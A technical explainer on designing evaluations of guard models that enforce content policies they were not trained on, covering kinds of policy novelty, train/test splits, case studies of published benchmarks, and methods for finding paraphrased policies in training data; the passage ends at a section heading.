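# Designing evaluations of how language models apply written policies they were not trained on

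## What it means for a policy to be unseen

Online platforms, companies and AI developers write policies on what people may post on their services or ask of their chatbots, and many now use language models to enforce them. A policy consists of one or more rules, each a clause that a reader can judge broken or not broken on its own. A guard model is a language model that reads a piece of content, usually together with a policy, and returns a decision on whether the content breaks the policy. Policies differ between services and change often, so a guard model is far more useful if it can enforce a policy it was not trained on. Researchers call such a policy "unseen", but they use the word for several different situations, some of them much harder for a model than others.

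### One message, two correct verdicts

Take an invented marketplace for second-hand goods, Attic, with a policy of three rules:

1. Do not offer knives with a blade longer than 10 cm.
2. Do not post another person's home address or phone number.
3. Do not insult other members.

A member posts: "Penknife for sale, 7 cm blade. Collect from my flat, 14 Mill Lane." The blade is short enough and the address is the seller's own, so the correct verdict is "allowed". If Attic then lowers the blade limit to 5 cm and changes nothing else, the correct verdict on the same message becomes "forbidden".

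The correct verdict *y* depends on both the policy *p* and the content *x*, so *y* = *f*(*p*, *x*). If *p*₀ is the original policy and *p*₁ is the stricter one, then *f*(*p*₀, *x*) = allowed and *f*(*p*₁, *x*) = forbidden. A message therefore has no correct verdict until a policy is specified, unlike in ordinary classification, where the target has the form *y* = *g*(*x*) and depends only on the message.

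Real services face this situation whenever they revise their rules. In the *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026), experts relabel an existing reference set after each policy update, so that every item has one label for the old policy and one for the new. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler case for AI agents (language models that act through software tools). A failed tool call breaks a rule against attempting an operation but not a rule against completing it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the idea to images, with 28 policy variants.

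The function *f* is defined only to the extent that the policy is clear. If two careful readers of Attic's third rule disagree about whether "typical of you" is an insult, there is no single *y* to score against. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a guard model with 9 billion parameters, therefore uses only policies on which human readers agree closely.

### Three kinds of system

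Some guard models have their list of harms built in. *GSPR* (2025) describes a typical one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, as trained on 14 predefined policies, with an output that consists of a safety label followed by a category. *RePolicy* (2026) puts WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard in the same class. Such systems return "safe" or "unsafe", often with the name of a harm. Developers traditionally build these classifiers from thousands of labelled examples, and the classifier, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "never actually sees the safety policy". In the notation above, *p* is a constant that training has absorbed into the model's weights, so the model would have to be retrained to apply Attic's new blade limit.

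*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes guards with a fixed set of training policies as overly conservative on unseen ones, but Feng and colleagues found a guard that missed most violations. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B caught 27.4% of the violations in their own test set of custom policies, and under 2% in DynaBench, a benchmark full of business rules such as bans on discounts. These findings are compatible, because a guard with a built-in list will tend to block too much when the new policy permits something on the list, and too little when the new policy forbids something that isn't on it.

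A second group of guard models takes any policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content, and returns a conclusion and its reasoning. CoPE returns a single token, 0 or 1. In Zhang, He and colleagues' *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 conversations, the policy has rules numbered 1 to *K*, and the verdict is the set *V* of rules that the conversation breaks. A yes-or-no verdict follows from *V* (the content is forbidden if *V* has at least one member) but doesn't show which rules were broken. A model that names five of six broken rules gets the yes-or-no verdict right and the set wrong, so scores in the two formats are not comparable, even on the same conversations.

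These groups are not sharply separated. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent versions of Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard can also take a written policy as input. The Qwen3Guard figures suggest, however, that a model can accept a policy without following it.

The remaining kind is the assistant, a model that answers users directly. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on its safety policies, a method it calls deliberative alignment. But as *SpecAlign* (2026) points out, a provider may deploy one base model in a consumer product, an enterprise tool and a regional service, each with its own specification. The assistant must then follow a policy in its prompt that differs from the one it learned. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), an early paper on this problem, found that instructions and demonstrations in the prompt did not reliably change a model's safety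 behaviour.

An assistant does not output a label, so evaluators have to infer its verdict from its behaviour. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between complying with the request, guiding the user towards something safer, and rejecting the request. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to mark the response YES, NO or NA (not applicable) on every clause of the specification, and a single NO on a safety clause makes the response unsafe. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers requests that involve several policies at once and call for a partly helpful answer. It lists what each response must provide and what it must avoid, and nine models failed on 33.1% of these requests. All three schemes rely on a judge to score the behaviour, and the judge can also make mistakes.

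### Five ways a test case can be new

Suppose a developer has trained a guard model on Attic's original policy with a large set of labelled listings. A test case can then differ from the training data in five ways.

| What is new | Example from Attic | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Content, under the old policy | A listing absent from training: "Machete, 40 cm, hardly used" | Forbidden |
| Wording of the policy | Rule 1 becomes "Members may not sell blades exceeding ten centimetres" | Penknife still allowed |
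| Threshold or exception | The blade limit drops from 10 cm to 5 cm | Penknife now forbidden |
| Combination of familiar parts | "A knife listing may not give a home address, even the seller's own" | Penknife now forbidden |
| Concept | "Do not list tethered goods: devices that stop working when the previous owner closes an account" | Penknife allowed; a thermostat locked to the seller's account forbidden |

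Rewording a rule and moving its threshold may each change only a few words, but a rewording should leave every verdict the same, while a new threshold should change some verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a case in which a rewording changed the verdict. An agent scraped a competitor's prices without checking the terms of service, and Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy said "must not" but safe when it said "is prohibited from". The paper also reports that GPT-5.4-mini correctly changed its verdict on a borderline marketing email from "unsafe" to "safe" when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

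Moving a threshold changes the verdict only for content that falls between the old limit and the new one, such as the 7 cm penknife. The machete is forbidden under both limits, so the verdict on it doesn't show whether the model applied the new limit or the old one.

The combination in the table joins two subjects from the training policy, knife listings and home addresses, but neither old rule alone forbids a short penknife offered from the seller's own flat. "Tethered goods" is a new concept, because the idea of a device that depends on somebody's account can't be built from rules about blade lengths, other people's addresses or insults. Combinations and new concepts are not always this easy to tell apart, and the distinction always depends on the particular training set.

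A case can also be new in more than one way. The machete listing under the 5 cm limit, for example, has new content and a new threshold, so it helps to record whether the content is new separately from whether the policy is new.

Published claims about unseen policies fall in different rows of this table. To train and test CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues made variants of each starting policy by tightening it, loosening it, rephrasing it or deleting subcategories, then held out a random selection. The held-out variants cover the same seven harm areas as the training data, so CoPE's F1 score of 91% on hate speech is mostly evidence about wording, thresholds and exceptions. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are true violations with the share of violations caught.) Si and colleagues tested their assistant on 5,361 queries about five risk labels absent from its training, which is closer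 to testing a new concept. In DynaBench, test policies count as unseen because they share no individual rule with the training policies.

Pham and colleagues use "unseen" most loosely, calling a case "policy-unseen" when the decision depends on an externally supplied policy. They apply the label to two benchmarks. Their training method raised F1 by 60.5 points on one and 18.3 on the other, so the label predicts little about the size of the effect.

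### Absent from post-training, present in pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers shape it for a purpose with far less data, chosen more carefully. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company post-trained its guard models from the general gpt-oss models, so the guard models kept whatever those models had learned from the web. When a developer reports that a policy was absent from training, the statement nearly always concerns the policy-enforcement part of post-training. In this report, an "unseen policy" is one that was absent from that part.

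Many real policies are public. Platforms post their community rules, AI developers publish their model specifications, and OpenAI has released teen safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. Any of these may be in a later model's pretraining data, along with news reports and arguments about how to apply them. Direct proof that a given model was trained on a given policy is hard to get because outsiders rarely see the training data. *GMP* (2026) presents a moderation benchmark whose material was rewritten and merged to reduce contamination, but acknowledges that it cannot ensure this material is isolated from the pretraining data of closed models.

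An invented policy removes the risk that the model has read that text, but not the model's familiarity with the ideas. No pretraining corpus contains Attic's rules, but many web pages discuss limits on blade length, and many owners have complained about devices locked to a stranger's account. The concept of "tethered goods" was not in the policy training, but pretraining probably covered it. The hardest level of *SafePyramid* tries to remove this familiarity too, by rewriting each policy in terms of fully fictional concepts that the prompt defines.

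Earlier training can also interfere with how a model applies an unseen policy. *GMP* found that models struggle when a rule contradicts their existing judgments. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure this effect in two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first asked each model to keep or remove 500 medical claims and 500 social-media posts without a policy, then put a more permissive or more restrictive policy in the system prompt. The permissive policy reversed 51–80% of the original removals, while the restrictive one reversed 10–67% of the original approvals.

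Those figures probably overstate the resistance. The researchers counted every item that a model had at first allowed as a conflict with the restrictive policy, including items that the restrictive policy also allows. A model that correctly approves a mainstream medical claim both times is therefore counted as resisting. Distinguishing resistance from correct answers requires the value of *f*(*p*, *x*) for each item under the new policy, which a count of changed answers doesn't provide.

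### Why one score for all five kinds fails

Let *a*ₖ be a model's accuracy on novelty of kind *k*, and *w*ₖ the share of test cases of that kind. The pooled score is the sum of *w*ₖ*a*ₖ over the five kinds. It depends on the weights as much as on the model, and the weights reflect whatever the test's builders found easy to collect. Consider two invented guard models with these accuracies, in per cent:

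| | New content | New wording | Moved threshold | New combination | New concept | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 93 | 80 | 62 | 40 | 74 |
| Model B | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 74 |

The models tie when the five kinds of case have equal shares of the test. If 40% of the cases are new content, 40% new wording, 10% moved thresholds and 5% each of new combinations and new concepts, A scores 88.3 and B 76.1. If those shares are reversed, so that combinations and concepts make up 80% of the test, A drops to 58.2 and B scores 71.9, though neither model has changed. A would suit a company that rewrites its rules once a year in plainer language, and B would suit one that expects kinds of abuse nobody has named yet, but neither company could tell this from the pooled score.

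Pooling can also hide a model that does not use the policy text. A guard that repeats the verdicts it learned under *p*₀ loses no accuracy when only the wording changes, because the old verdicts are still correct. When a threshold moves, it fails only on content between the old and new limits. If a fifth of the threshold cases lie there, it can score 80% on the threshold cases without using the new limit, the same score as Model A in the table.

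Published results show similar reversals in ranking. On *SafePyramid*, xAI's Grok-4.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-HY3-Preview have close average exact-match scores, 25.1% and 27.4%. On policies whose rules stand alone, Grok named exactly the right set of broken rules in 52.7% of cases and Hunyuan in 39.2%. Hunyuan led when exceptions and conditions tied the rules together, by 31.9% to 19.3%, and under the fictional frameworks, by 11.1% to 3.5%. GPT-5.5, which averaged 34.9%, fell from 54.0% to 35.3% to 12.9% across the three levels. Novelty may not be the whole reason for the decline, because the policies also grow from about 16 rules to 29 and then 33, and the average input grows from 1,600 tokens to 4,300.

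## Choosing which policies to hold out

The builders of a test determine which of the five kinds of novelty it contains by choosing what to hold out of training. They can hold out single messages, particular wordings, named categories or whole subjects. To interpret a score on this held-out split, a reader has to know what its policies have in common with the training policies.

### Making the split

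Suppose that Attic belongs to a group of six trading sites, and that one developer wants to train a guard model for the whole group. The split takes six steps:

1. List every policy that will take part in training, including any that came with a public dataset or that a language model will write.
2. Break each policy into its rules. The six sites have 24 rules between them.
3. Group the rules into policy families by the harm they address, whatever name each site gives it. Here the families are weapons (5 rules), personal data (4), insults (5), counterfeits (4), medicines (3) and payment outside the site (3).
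4. Assign each family as a whole to training or to testing. The developer withholds insults and medicines, 8 rules out of 24.
5. Only now write paraphrases, stricter or looser variants and labelled examples, and keep each one on the side of the rule it came from.
6. Divide the messages separately from the policies, so that some messages occur only in the test.

The list in step 1 is often longer than the developer expects, because guard models are commonly trained on public safety datasets whose labels are turned into policies. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on business rules and four such datasets, and made 60 policies for one dataset alone. A guard model trained on that mixture has been trained on hate speech policies, even if nobody set out to write one.

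Grouping rules into families takes judgement, and the names sites give their rules are a poor guide. One site may file insults under "respect" and another under "harassment". Some rules also belong to two families. For example, "Do not threaten to reveal where a member lives" concerns both insults and personal data. The safest course is to put both families on the same side of the split, or to drop the rule that connects them.

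A single policy can also contain rules from several families. Attic's own policy contains one rule that the developer has withheld, the ban on insults, and two that stay in training. Moving the whole policy to the test set would put its knife rule there while other weapons rules stay in training. Deleting the insult rule from the training copy and relabelling the messages is cleaner. Under the trimmed policy, the correct label for a message that merely insults another member is "allowed". But a model that sees thousands of insults labelled "allowed" may learn that insults are harmless, and then miss them when the withheld rule appears. The developer can remove insulting messages from training, or keep some and mark them to measure the effect.

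Step 5 comes late because a developer who writes the variants first and then splits them at random will have versions of the same rule in both the training and held-out sets. Even when the steps are done in order, a paraphrase of a withheld rule can enter the training data through another dataset, and finding it takes a separate search.

### Crossing policies with content

With policies and messages divided independently, the test has four cells:

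| | Content from training | New content |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy from training** | Baseline: how well the model learned the training material | Effect of new messages alone |
| **Unseen policy** | Effect of a new policy alone, on messages the model has met before | Both effects together, as in most real use |

The baseline cell should pair a training message with a training policy that did not appear with it in training. Otherwise the model can score well by recalling the pair. The top right cell, which tests new listings under the training policies, is the ordinary machine learning test set.

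The lower left cell uses the insulting messages that the developer kept in the training data. They were labeled "allowed" there because no rule in the trimmed policies forbade them. The test policy includes the withheld rule, so the correct verdict is now "forbidden". A model will get these messages wrong if it recalls the verdict it learned for them instead of applying the policy. It may do better in the lower right cell, even though more is new there, because it has no earlier verdict to recall.

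Two invented models show why a test needs more than the corners. Accuracies are in per cent:

| | Both from training | New content only | New policy only | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 96 | 92 | 78 | 74 |
| Model D | 96 | 78 | 92 | 74 |

Models C and D both lose 22 points between the baseline and the cell where both the policy and the content are new. Model C loses 18 points when only the policy changes and 4 when only the content does, while Model D loses 4 and 18. C probably needs a wider range of policies in training, and D a wider range of listings. A developer who tested only the baseline and the cell where both are new would miss this difference.

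The rows can also differ because the unseen policies are harder. In DynaBench, a benchmark by Hoover and colleagues, training policies have a median of 4 rules and test policies a median of 10. One check is to run the base model, before any guard training, on all four cells. Every cell is new to that model, so a difference between its rows reflects difficulty. Another check is to train a second model with different families withheld, so that each family is seen in one run and unseen in the other. This requires another training run but doesn't depend on how the base model behaves.

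Few published evaluations report results for all four cells. *PolicyShiftGuard* at least reports the two rows separately, with one split for policy families used in training and one for held-out definitions. Most other papers report only one cell, and it isn't always the one their description suggests.

### What each choice leaves in common with training

A family is only one of the units that a developer can withhold. The table sets out seven, with examples from the six sites.

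| Unit withheld | Example | What training and test still share |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One listing for a machete | The policy, word for word |
| Wording | A paraphrase of the knife rule | The meaning of the rule, and so every verdict |
| Category name | "Harassment" withheld, "bullying" kept | Much of the harm, under a neighbouring name |
| Family | All rules on insults | Drafting style, labelling method, the usual form of exceptions |
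| Industry domain | All rules of the group's car-parts site | Harms found in every trade, such as insults and fraud |
| Author or generating pipeline | Rules by an outside lawyer | The subjects, since outsiders also write about knives |
| Date of writing | Rules adopted after training ended | Whatever the new rules copied from the old ones |

Withholding one of these units doesn't withhold the others. A developer can keep every rule on insults out of training but still have one person write both the training and test data, or can bring in an outside author who writes about the same six subjects. Withholding a family and changing the author removes more of the overlap between training and test data than doing either alone.

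Unlike the other units, the date of writing can rule out that a policy's text was in pretraining, if the policy appeared after the base model's developers had finished collecting their pretraining data. But a revised policy usually repeats most of its predecessor. If Attic's next policy lowers the blade limit and keeps the other two rules, only one of the three rules has changed, and only by a number. A split by date therefore still needs the rule-by-rule comparison.

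### New content under familiar policies

The mildest split withholds only items. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) starts with 733 trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent took on websites such as a shop or a code repository. GPT-4o proposed two or three short policies for each trajectory, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without prior confirmation, and 2,195 policies remained after curation. The benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, contains 59,997 policy-trajectory pairs. The researchers put 80% of the trajectories in the training set and 20% in the test set, so no trajectory appears in both.

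Wen and colleagues describe no such separation for the policies. Each policy occurs in about 27 pairs on average, so if its trajectories are assigned at random, it is almost certain to appear in both training and test. The standard test therefore belongs in the top right cell, with new content and old policies. It is a sensible test for a company whose rules are stable and whose agents' tasks change daily. Wen and colleagues also tested their guard on website domains absent from its training, which is a stricter split, although GPT-4o drafted the policies for those domains too.

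An experiment by Pham and colleagues shows how much this sharing can matter. Their guard model, UniGuard, has only 0.6 billion parameters. It learned from 1,000 safety cases, which they rewrote as prompts, conversations and agent logs, without custom policies. In a variant of the experiment they added examples built from the training part of PolicyGuardBench, policies included, and measured F1 on three benchmarks:

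| Benchmark | Without added policies | With added policies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuardBench | 64.78 | 70.26 | +5.48 |
| ATBench (agent logs) | 66.40 | 66.54 | +0.14 |
| DynaBench | 74.93 | 75.32 | +0.39 |

Pham and colleagues expected the large gain, since the added policies come from the same domain as the test policies. Many of the added policies are probably identical to test policies, given how Wen and colleagues divided their data. DynaBench also has custom policies, but they come from another source, and the gain there is a handful of verdicts out of 543. If the added examples had taught the model to read policies in general, its DynaBench score should have risen more. The experiment used one small model and one source of added policies, so it can't rule out that a larger model or a more varied set of policies would produce that general ability. But it shows that a five-point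 gain on a benchmark's own test half may hardly transfer to another benchmark.

Another agent benchmark, *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), deliberately uses the same ten families of policy templates in training and testing. The families include time windows, amount limits and dual approval. A program generates policies by filling in the templates, so "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes "Each transfer must not exceed $500" once it has found a transfer tool in a simulated business. Training uses 698 simulated businesses and the test uses 254 others, of which 67 come from groups absent from training and count as "out-of-domain".

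The trained guard let a forbidden action through in 8.22% of the attack episodes in familiar groups and 7.89% in unfamiliar ones. Before training, the same model with the same prompt had let through 19.63% and 17.11%. The training clearly helped, and the guard did no worse with unfamiliar kinds of business. But practice with amount limits on bank transfers prepares a guard well for amount limits on hotel refunds, so the figures don't show how it would handle an eleventh family.

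### Variants of policies already in training

The tests for both CoPE guard models withhold policies and content together. For the original CoPE, Chakrabarti and colleagues held out random messages and random policy variants. Each starting policy has four stricter or looser versions. In some harm areas, the starting policy and its four versions each have three to five further variants, which keep the same wording except for a deleted subcategory or definition. One starting policy can therefore lead to 15 to 25 variants.

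Random selection from such a tree nearly always leaves a close relative of each withheld offshoot in training. For example, a tree might have five versions with four offshoots each, with four of the 20 offshoots withheld at random. A withheld offshoot has no sibling in training only if its three siblings are the other three withheld. There are 969 ways to choose three offshoots from the remaining 19, so the chance of this is 1 in 969.

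Sibling policies require opposite verdicts on some of the same messages, so a model that merely recalled one sibling's verdicts would get those messages wrong under the other. This makes the test useful for a platform that revises its hate-speech policy every few months and needs a model that notices such differences.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also ran one test with a policy from outside, on Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

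| | Own hate-speech test | Ethos |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 91 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 84 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74 | 83 |

CoPE's lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 17 points to 1 on Ethos. CoPE may have learned how its own policies are drafted and lost that advantage on a policy written by someone else. Or Ethos may use an ordinary definition of hate speech that Llama Guard's built-in list covers well enough. The messages, the policy and the labellers all changed at once, so the scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

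For the second model, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* (2026) states that training and test share no message text and no policy text. That excludes verbatim copies but not close variants. The test also covers the same seven harm areas, and the same team wrote its policies. CoPE-B's average F1 was 0.81, against 0.76 for the general Gemma model it was built from. CoPE-B scored higher than Gemma on toxic speech (0.80 against 0.65) and violence (0.75 against 0.63), but lower on drugs (0.76 against 0.81) and sexual content (0.81 against 0.87).

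Toxic speech showed the largest gain, and the CoPE paper defines it unusually, as incivility towards other participants in the conversation. CoPE-B may be better at following unusual definitions in general, or it may have learned this particular one from the training variants. A test written entirely by one team can't distinguish between these explanations, but adding a toxicity policy by an outside author, with a different unusual definition, would help.

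### AdaGuard's withheld category names

The next case, *AdaGuard* (Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), looks at first like a split by family. This guard model, which is unrelated to Feng and colleagues' agent guard of the same name, takes a message and a list of policies and gives a verdict on each policy. Its developers created the training policies by having a language model expand each category label from publicly available safety datasets into several descriptions.

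To build the split, they converted the names of 130 harm categories into vectors that represent their meaning. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the vectors into 20 groups, which they describe as broad families of harm. They picked one category at random from each group and removed its messages and policies before writing any training policies. Removing this material first was right because it prevented variants of the withheld categories from entering the training data through those policies.

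This selection, however, is poorly suited to testing new families. Withholding 20 of the 130 categories leaves 110 in training, an average of 5.5 in each of the 20 groups. Every withheld category therefore had relatives in training, unless it was the only member of its group. A split by family would have withheld entire groups, for example four of the 20.

Even withholding whole groups might not have been enough, because the groups were based only on category names. The 20 withheld categories include spyware, software "designed to spread and damage computers", and "cyberattack". Each group supplied one withheld category, so these three must have come from different groups. Withholding the entire spyware group would still have left other malicious software in training.

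A second complication was that the test messages, which came from other datasets or from the test portions of datasets used in training, often had labels that didn't match any of the 20 withheld categories. Few of them would have broken a withheld policy, so the developers generated more policies for the categories that the test messages did have. They had a Claude model sort all the test policies into 15 broad categories, including hate speech, violence, self-harm, malware and sexual content.

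Rad and colleagues correctly report "no exact overlap" between these 15 names and the category names in training, but a model coined the 15 names afterward, and a new heading such as "Violence & Physical Harm" would be unlikely to match an old dataset label. None of the 20 categories withheld at the start mentions violence or self-harm by name. The test policies on those subjects probably came from the later additions, and no step in the described procedure kept either subject out of training. The training data certainly included some hate speech, because one of its sources is ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written hate speech.

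On this test AdaGuard reached an F1 of 88.2%. Gemma-4-26B, a general model without any guard training, reached 88.8%.

| Model | Guard training | F1 on AdaGuard's test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | None | 88.8 |
| AdaGuard | Custom policies | 88.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Custom policies | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 85.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | Built-in list of harms | 77.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Built-in list of harms | 73.7 |

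AdaGuard matches the other leading model at a fraction of its size, which is valuable to a company that must check every message cheaply. Its score is weaker evidence of generalization. If a model with no guard training does equally well, a high score doesn't show that a skill carried over from the training policies to the test policies. The two gpt-oss models support this, since their scores differ by less than a point even though OpenAI gave only one of them guard training.

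A better comparison is the same model before and after training. For this, Rad and colleagues score each policy separately, which gives lower figures. The small Gemma model they built AdaGuard on rises from 74.8 to 80.1. A second model, Nemotron Nano 4B, rises from 26.8 to 64.5, but it starts so low that part of its gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. The stronger Gemma model's gain of about five points is the most direct sign that the training helped with policy texts it did not contain.

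WildGuard has a built-in list of harms, yet it scored 77.5% on a test of custom policies, within 11 points of AdaGuard. On DynaBench, whose rules mostly concern business, Hoover and colleagues measured 20.9% for WildGuard. Part of the gap may come from the calculation, since Rad and colleagues average F1 over both verdicts. The main reason is probably that their test pairs each message with about seven policies and counts it as a violation if it breaks any of them. A harmful message will usually break at least one, so a guard can often find the right answer by judging whether the message is harmful in general.

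The developers point out that one synthetic pipeline produced both the training and the test data, and they name policies from real deployments as the next step. Their instructions for writing complex policies contain two example answers, and each ends by permitting a related legitimate use, journalism in one and lawful professional practice in the other. A guard that learned to excuse journalism by default would do well on policies from this pipeline but fail on a policy that bans a subject outright.

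AdaGuard's split can show that a small model applies unseen policy descriptions to unseen messages when the harms are familiar and the drafting style is the same. To test harms absent from training, the developers would need to have a person check how the policies are grouped into families, withhold whole families from training, and use test policies written by another author.

### Changing the author, and withholding whole families

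*PolicyMem* (2026) withholds a whole taxonomy, or list of harm categories, rather than a single category. The researchers used five taxonomies and trained five times, each time leaving out one taxonomy and testing on it. The average AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random violation above a random permitted item, was 0.958 with all taxonomies in training and 0.930 on the withheld ones. The small loss is encouraging, but lists of harms from different organisations tend to overlap. Most include violence and hate, so leaving out one list may not remove any harm from the training data.

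DynaBench partly changes who writes the policies between training and test. For the training data, people wrote about 500 rules, and three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5) helped expand them to 5,000. Hoover and colleagues combined these rules into policies and had a language model paraphrase them, for a total of 40,000 policies. For the test, they worked with industry partners to choose 12 kinds of business impact and 16 ways in which a guard might fail. They describe the test policies as human-written. Language models helped write the conversations from short human descriptions of what the user and the agent do.

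Some of the 16 failure types are well suited to catching a guard that ignores the policy. In one, the policy permits content that a general safety list might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. Another requires counting, because the agent must connect the user to a person once the user has said "representative" four times, and not before.

No rule appears in both the mostly machine-written training set and the human-written test set. But the same research team directed work on both, and the two sets cover similar subjects. The team's 25 general topics for training rules include discounts, returns and false advertising, which are also obvious subjects for a business test. A training rule that allows returns only within 60 days and a test rule about refunds can be different rules from the same family. DynaBench's main score is therefore evidence about new rules, mostly by different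 authors, within a familiar domain.

The same paper contains a stricter test, in an experiment on what to include in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on safety datasets alone or on DynaBench's business rules alone, and tested each version on both subjects. F1 scores are in per cent:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | WildGuard test (safety) | DynaBench test (business) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
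| Safety datasets, with reasoning | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench, verdicts only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| DynaBench, with reasoning | 68.0 | 75.4 |

"With reasoning" means that the model also learned to write out its reasoning and then went through a round of reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for good answers.

Each model is tested on one subject whose training data it never saw, and training on business rules transferred better than training on safety data. Training on business rules raised the safety score by 27 points, about 70% of the gain from training on safety data directly, while training on safety data raised the business score by under 7 points, about 14% of the gain from direct training. One likely reason is that 5,000 different rules give a model more practice in reading rules than a few lists of harms do. Another is that Qwen already knew a good deal about violence and hate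 from pretraining and only needed to learn to use it in this task, whereas it could not work out from general knowledge how many days a particular shop allows for returns.

The separation of subjects is not perfect. Hoover and colleagues deliberately left safety categories out of the DynaBench training data, but its topics include age appropriateness and "sensitive topics", and one sample rule tells the agent to avoid references to warfare. A developer following the six steps above would have found such rules in step 3 and moved them.

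In the last two rows of the table, the version that learned only verdicts scores half a point higher on DynaBench's own test than the version that also learned to reason. On the safety test, the version with reasoning leads by almost 15 points. A developer who had used a looser split, testing only on new rules from the familiar domain, would have had good reason to drop the reasoning stage as a waste of money.

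## Finding paraphrased and near-duplicate policies in training data

The developer for the six trading sites withheld every rule on medicines from training. If a public safety dataset later brings a reworded version of one of these rules into the training mixture, that test rule has leaked, because the training data now contains an equivalent rule.

The withheld rule is "Do not sell prescription medicines unless a pharmacist has approved the listing." Here are four rules that the new dataset might contain:

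| Name | Rule in the training data | Same verdicts as the test rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Light edit | "Never sell prescription medicines unless a pharmacist has approved the listing" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Drugs that a doctor must prescribe may be listed only after a pharmacist signs off" | Yes |
| Reversed exception | "Do not sell prescription medicines even if a pharmacist has approved the listing" | No, opposite verdicts on approved listings |
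| Neighbour | "Do not sell vitamins after their expiry date" | No |

A good detector flags the light edit and the paraphrase and leaves the other two alone.

### From copied strings to meaning

The step that takes the least compute converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation and searches for identical strings. It finds verbatim copies but misses all four of these rules.

The next step is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. The test rule has 12 words and therefore five 8-grams. The light edit contains three of them, and the other rules contain none. The choice of *n* matters more for policies than for long documents. OpenAI used 13-grams to look for test questions in GPT-3's training data, but a 12-word rule has no 13-grams.

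*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a recent scan of this type. The team indexed the 8-grams of 208 benchmarks, extended each match in the training data token by token, gave rare n-grams more weight and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher. The main tally was 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. About 172,000 of the matches scored at least 0.95, so they were nearly exact copies. The report acknowledges that "a benchmark item that was paraphrased or translated will not be found." A low match count from such a scan is therefore evidence against copying, but the training data could still contain many paraphrases.

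Jaccard similarity counts many short runs instead of looking for one long one. For two sets of word sequences *A* and *B*, it is the number of sequences in both divided by the number in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The test rule has ten 3-word sequences and the light edit has nine. They share eight, so *J* = 8/11 = 0.73. The reversed exception scores 7/14 = 0.50. The paraphrase shares no sequence with the test rule and scores 0.

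Computing *J* for every pair is slow in a large corpus, so developers usually estimate it with MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into a pseudo-random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. The probability that two texts have the same smallest number equals *J*. With 128 hash functions, the share of matching minima estimates the light edit's *J* of 0.73 with a standard error of about 0.04. Because MinHash only estimates *J*, it does not find duplicates that *J* would miss.

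To catch the paraphrase, the developer needs to compare the texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 when the texts are similar in meaning. A language model then reads each pair shortlisted by the earlier steps, which take less compute, and judges whether the two rules require the same verdicts. In the table below, the overlap figures are exact counts, but the cosines and the judge's answers are invented to show a plausible pattern.

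| Training rule | Shared 8-grams, out of 5 | Jaccard, 3-word sequences | Cosine | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 3 | 0.73 | 0.97 | Duplicate |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | Duplicate |
| Reversed exception | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Different |
| Neighbour | 0 | 0.07 | 0.62 | Different |

No cut-off on cosine similarity classifies all four rules correctly. A cut-off low enough to catch the paraphrase also catches the rule with the reversed exception, which is closer to the test rule than the paraphrase is in every respect except the one that determines the verdict. The embedding step can therefore be used to shortlist possible duplicates, but not to decide which of them are duplicates.

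Embedding similarity also flags many false matches when all the texts come from one field. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues at Cisco, 2025) describes a search of general training sets for questions from cybersecurity benchmarks. In the Tülu 3 set, exact matching and n-grams found no questions from the CyberMetric-500 benchmark. Embedding similarity flagged 28% of the benchmark, but only 0.6% remained after a language model checked the matches. Shared vocabulary probably caused most of the false matches. Policies about the same harm also share vocabulary, and the AdaGuard team found that cosine similarity could not separate policies within a category.

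### Comparing rules instead of documents

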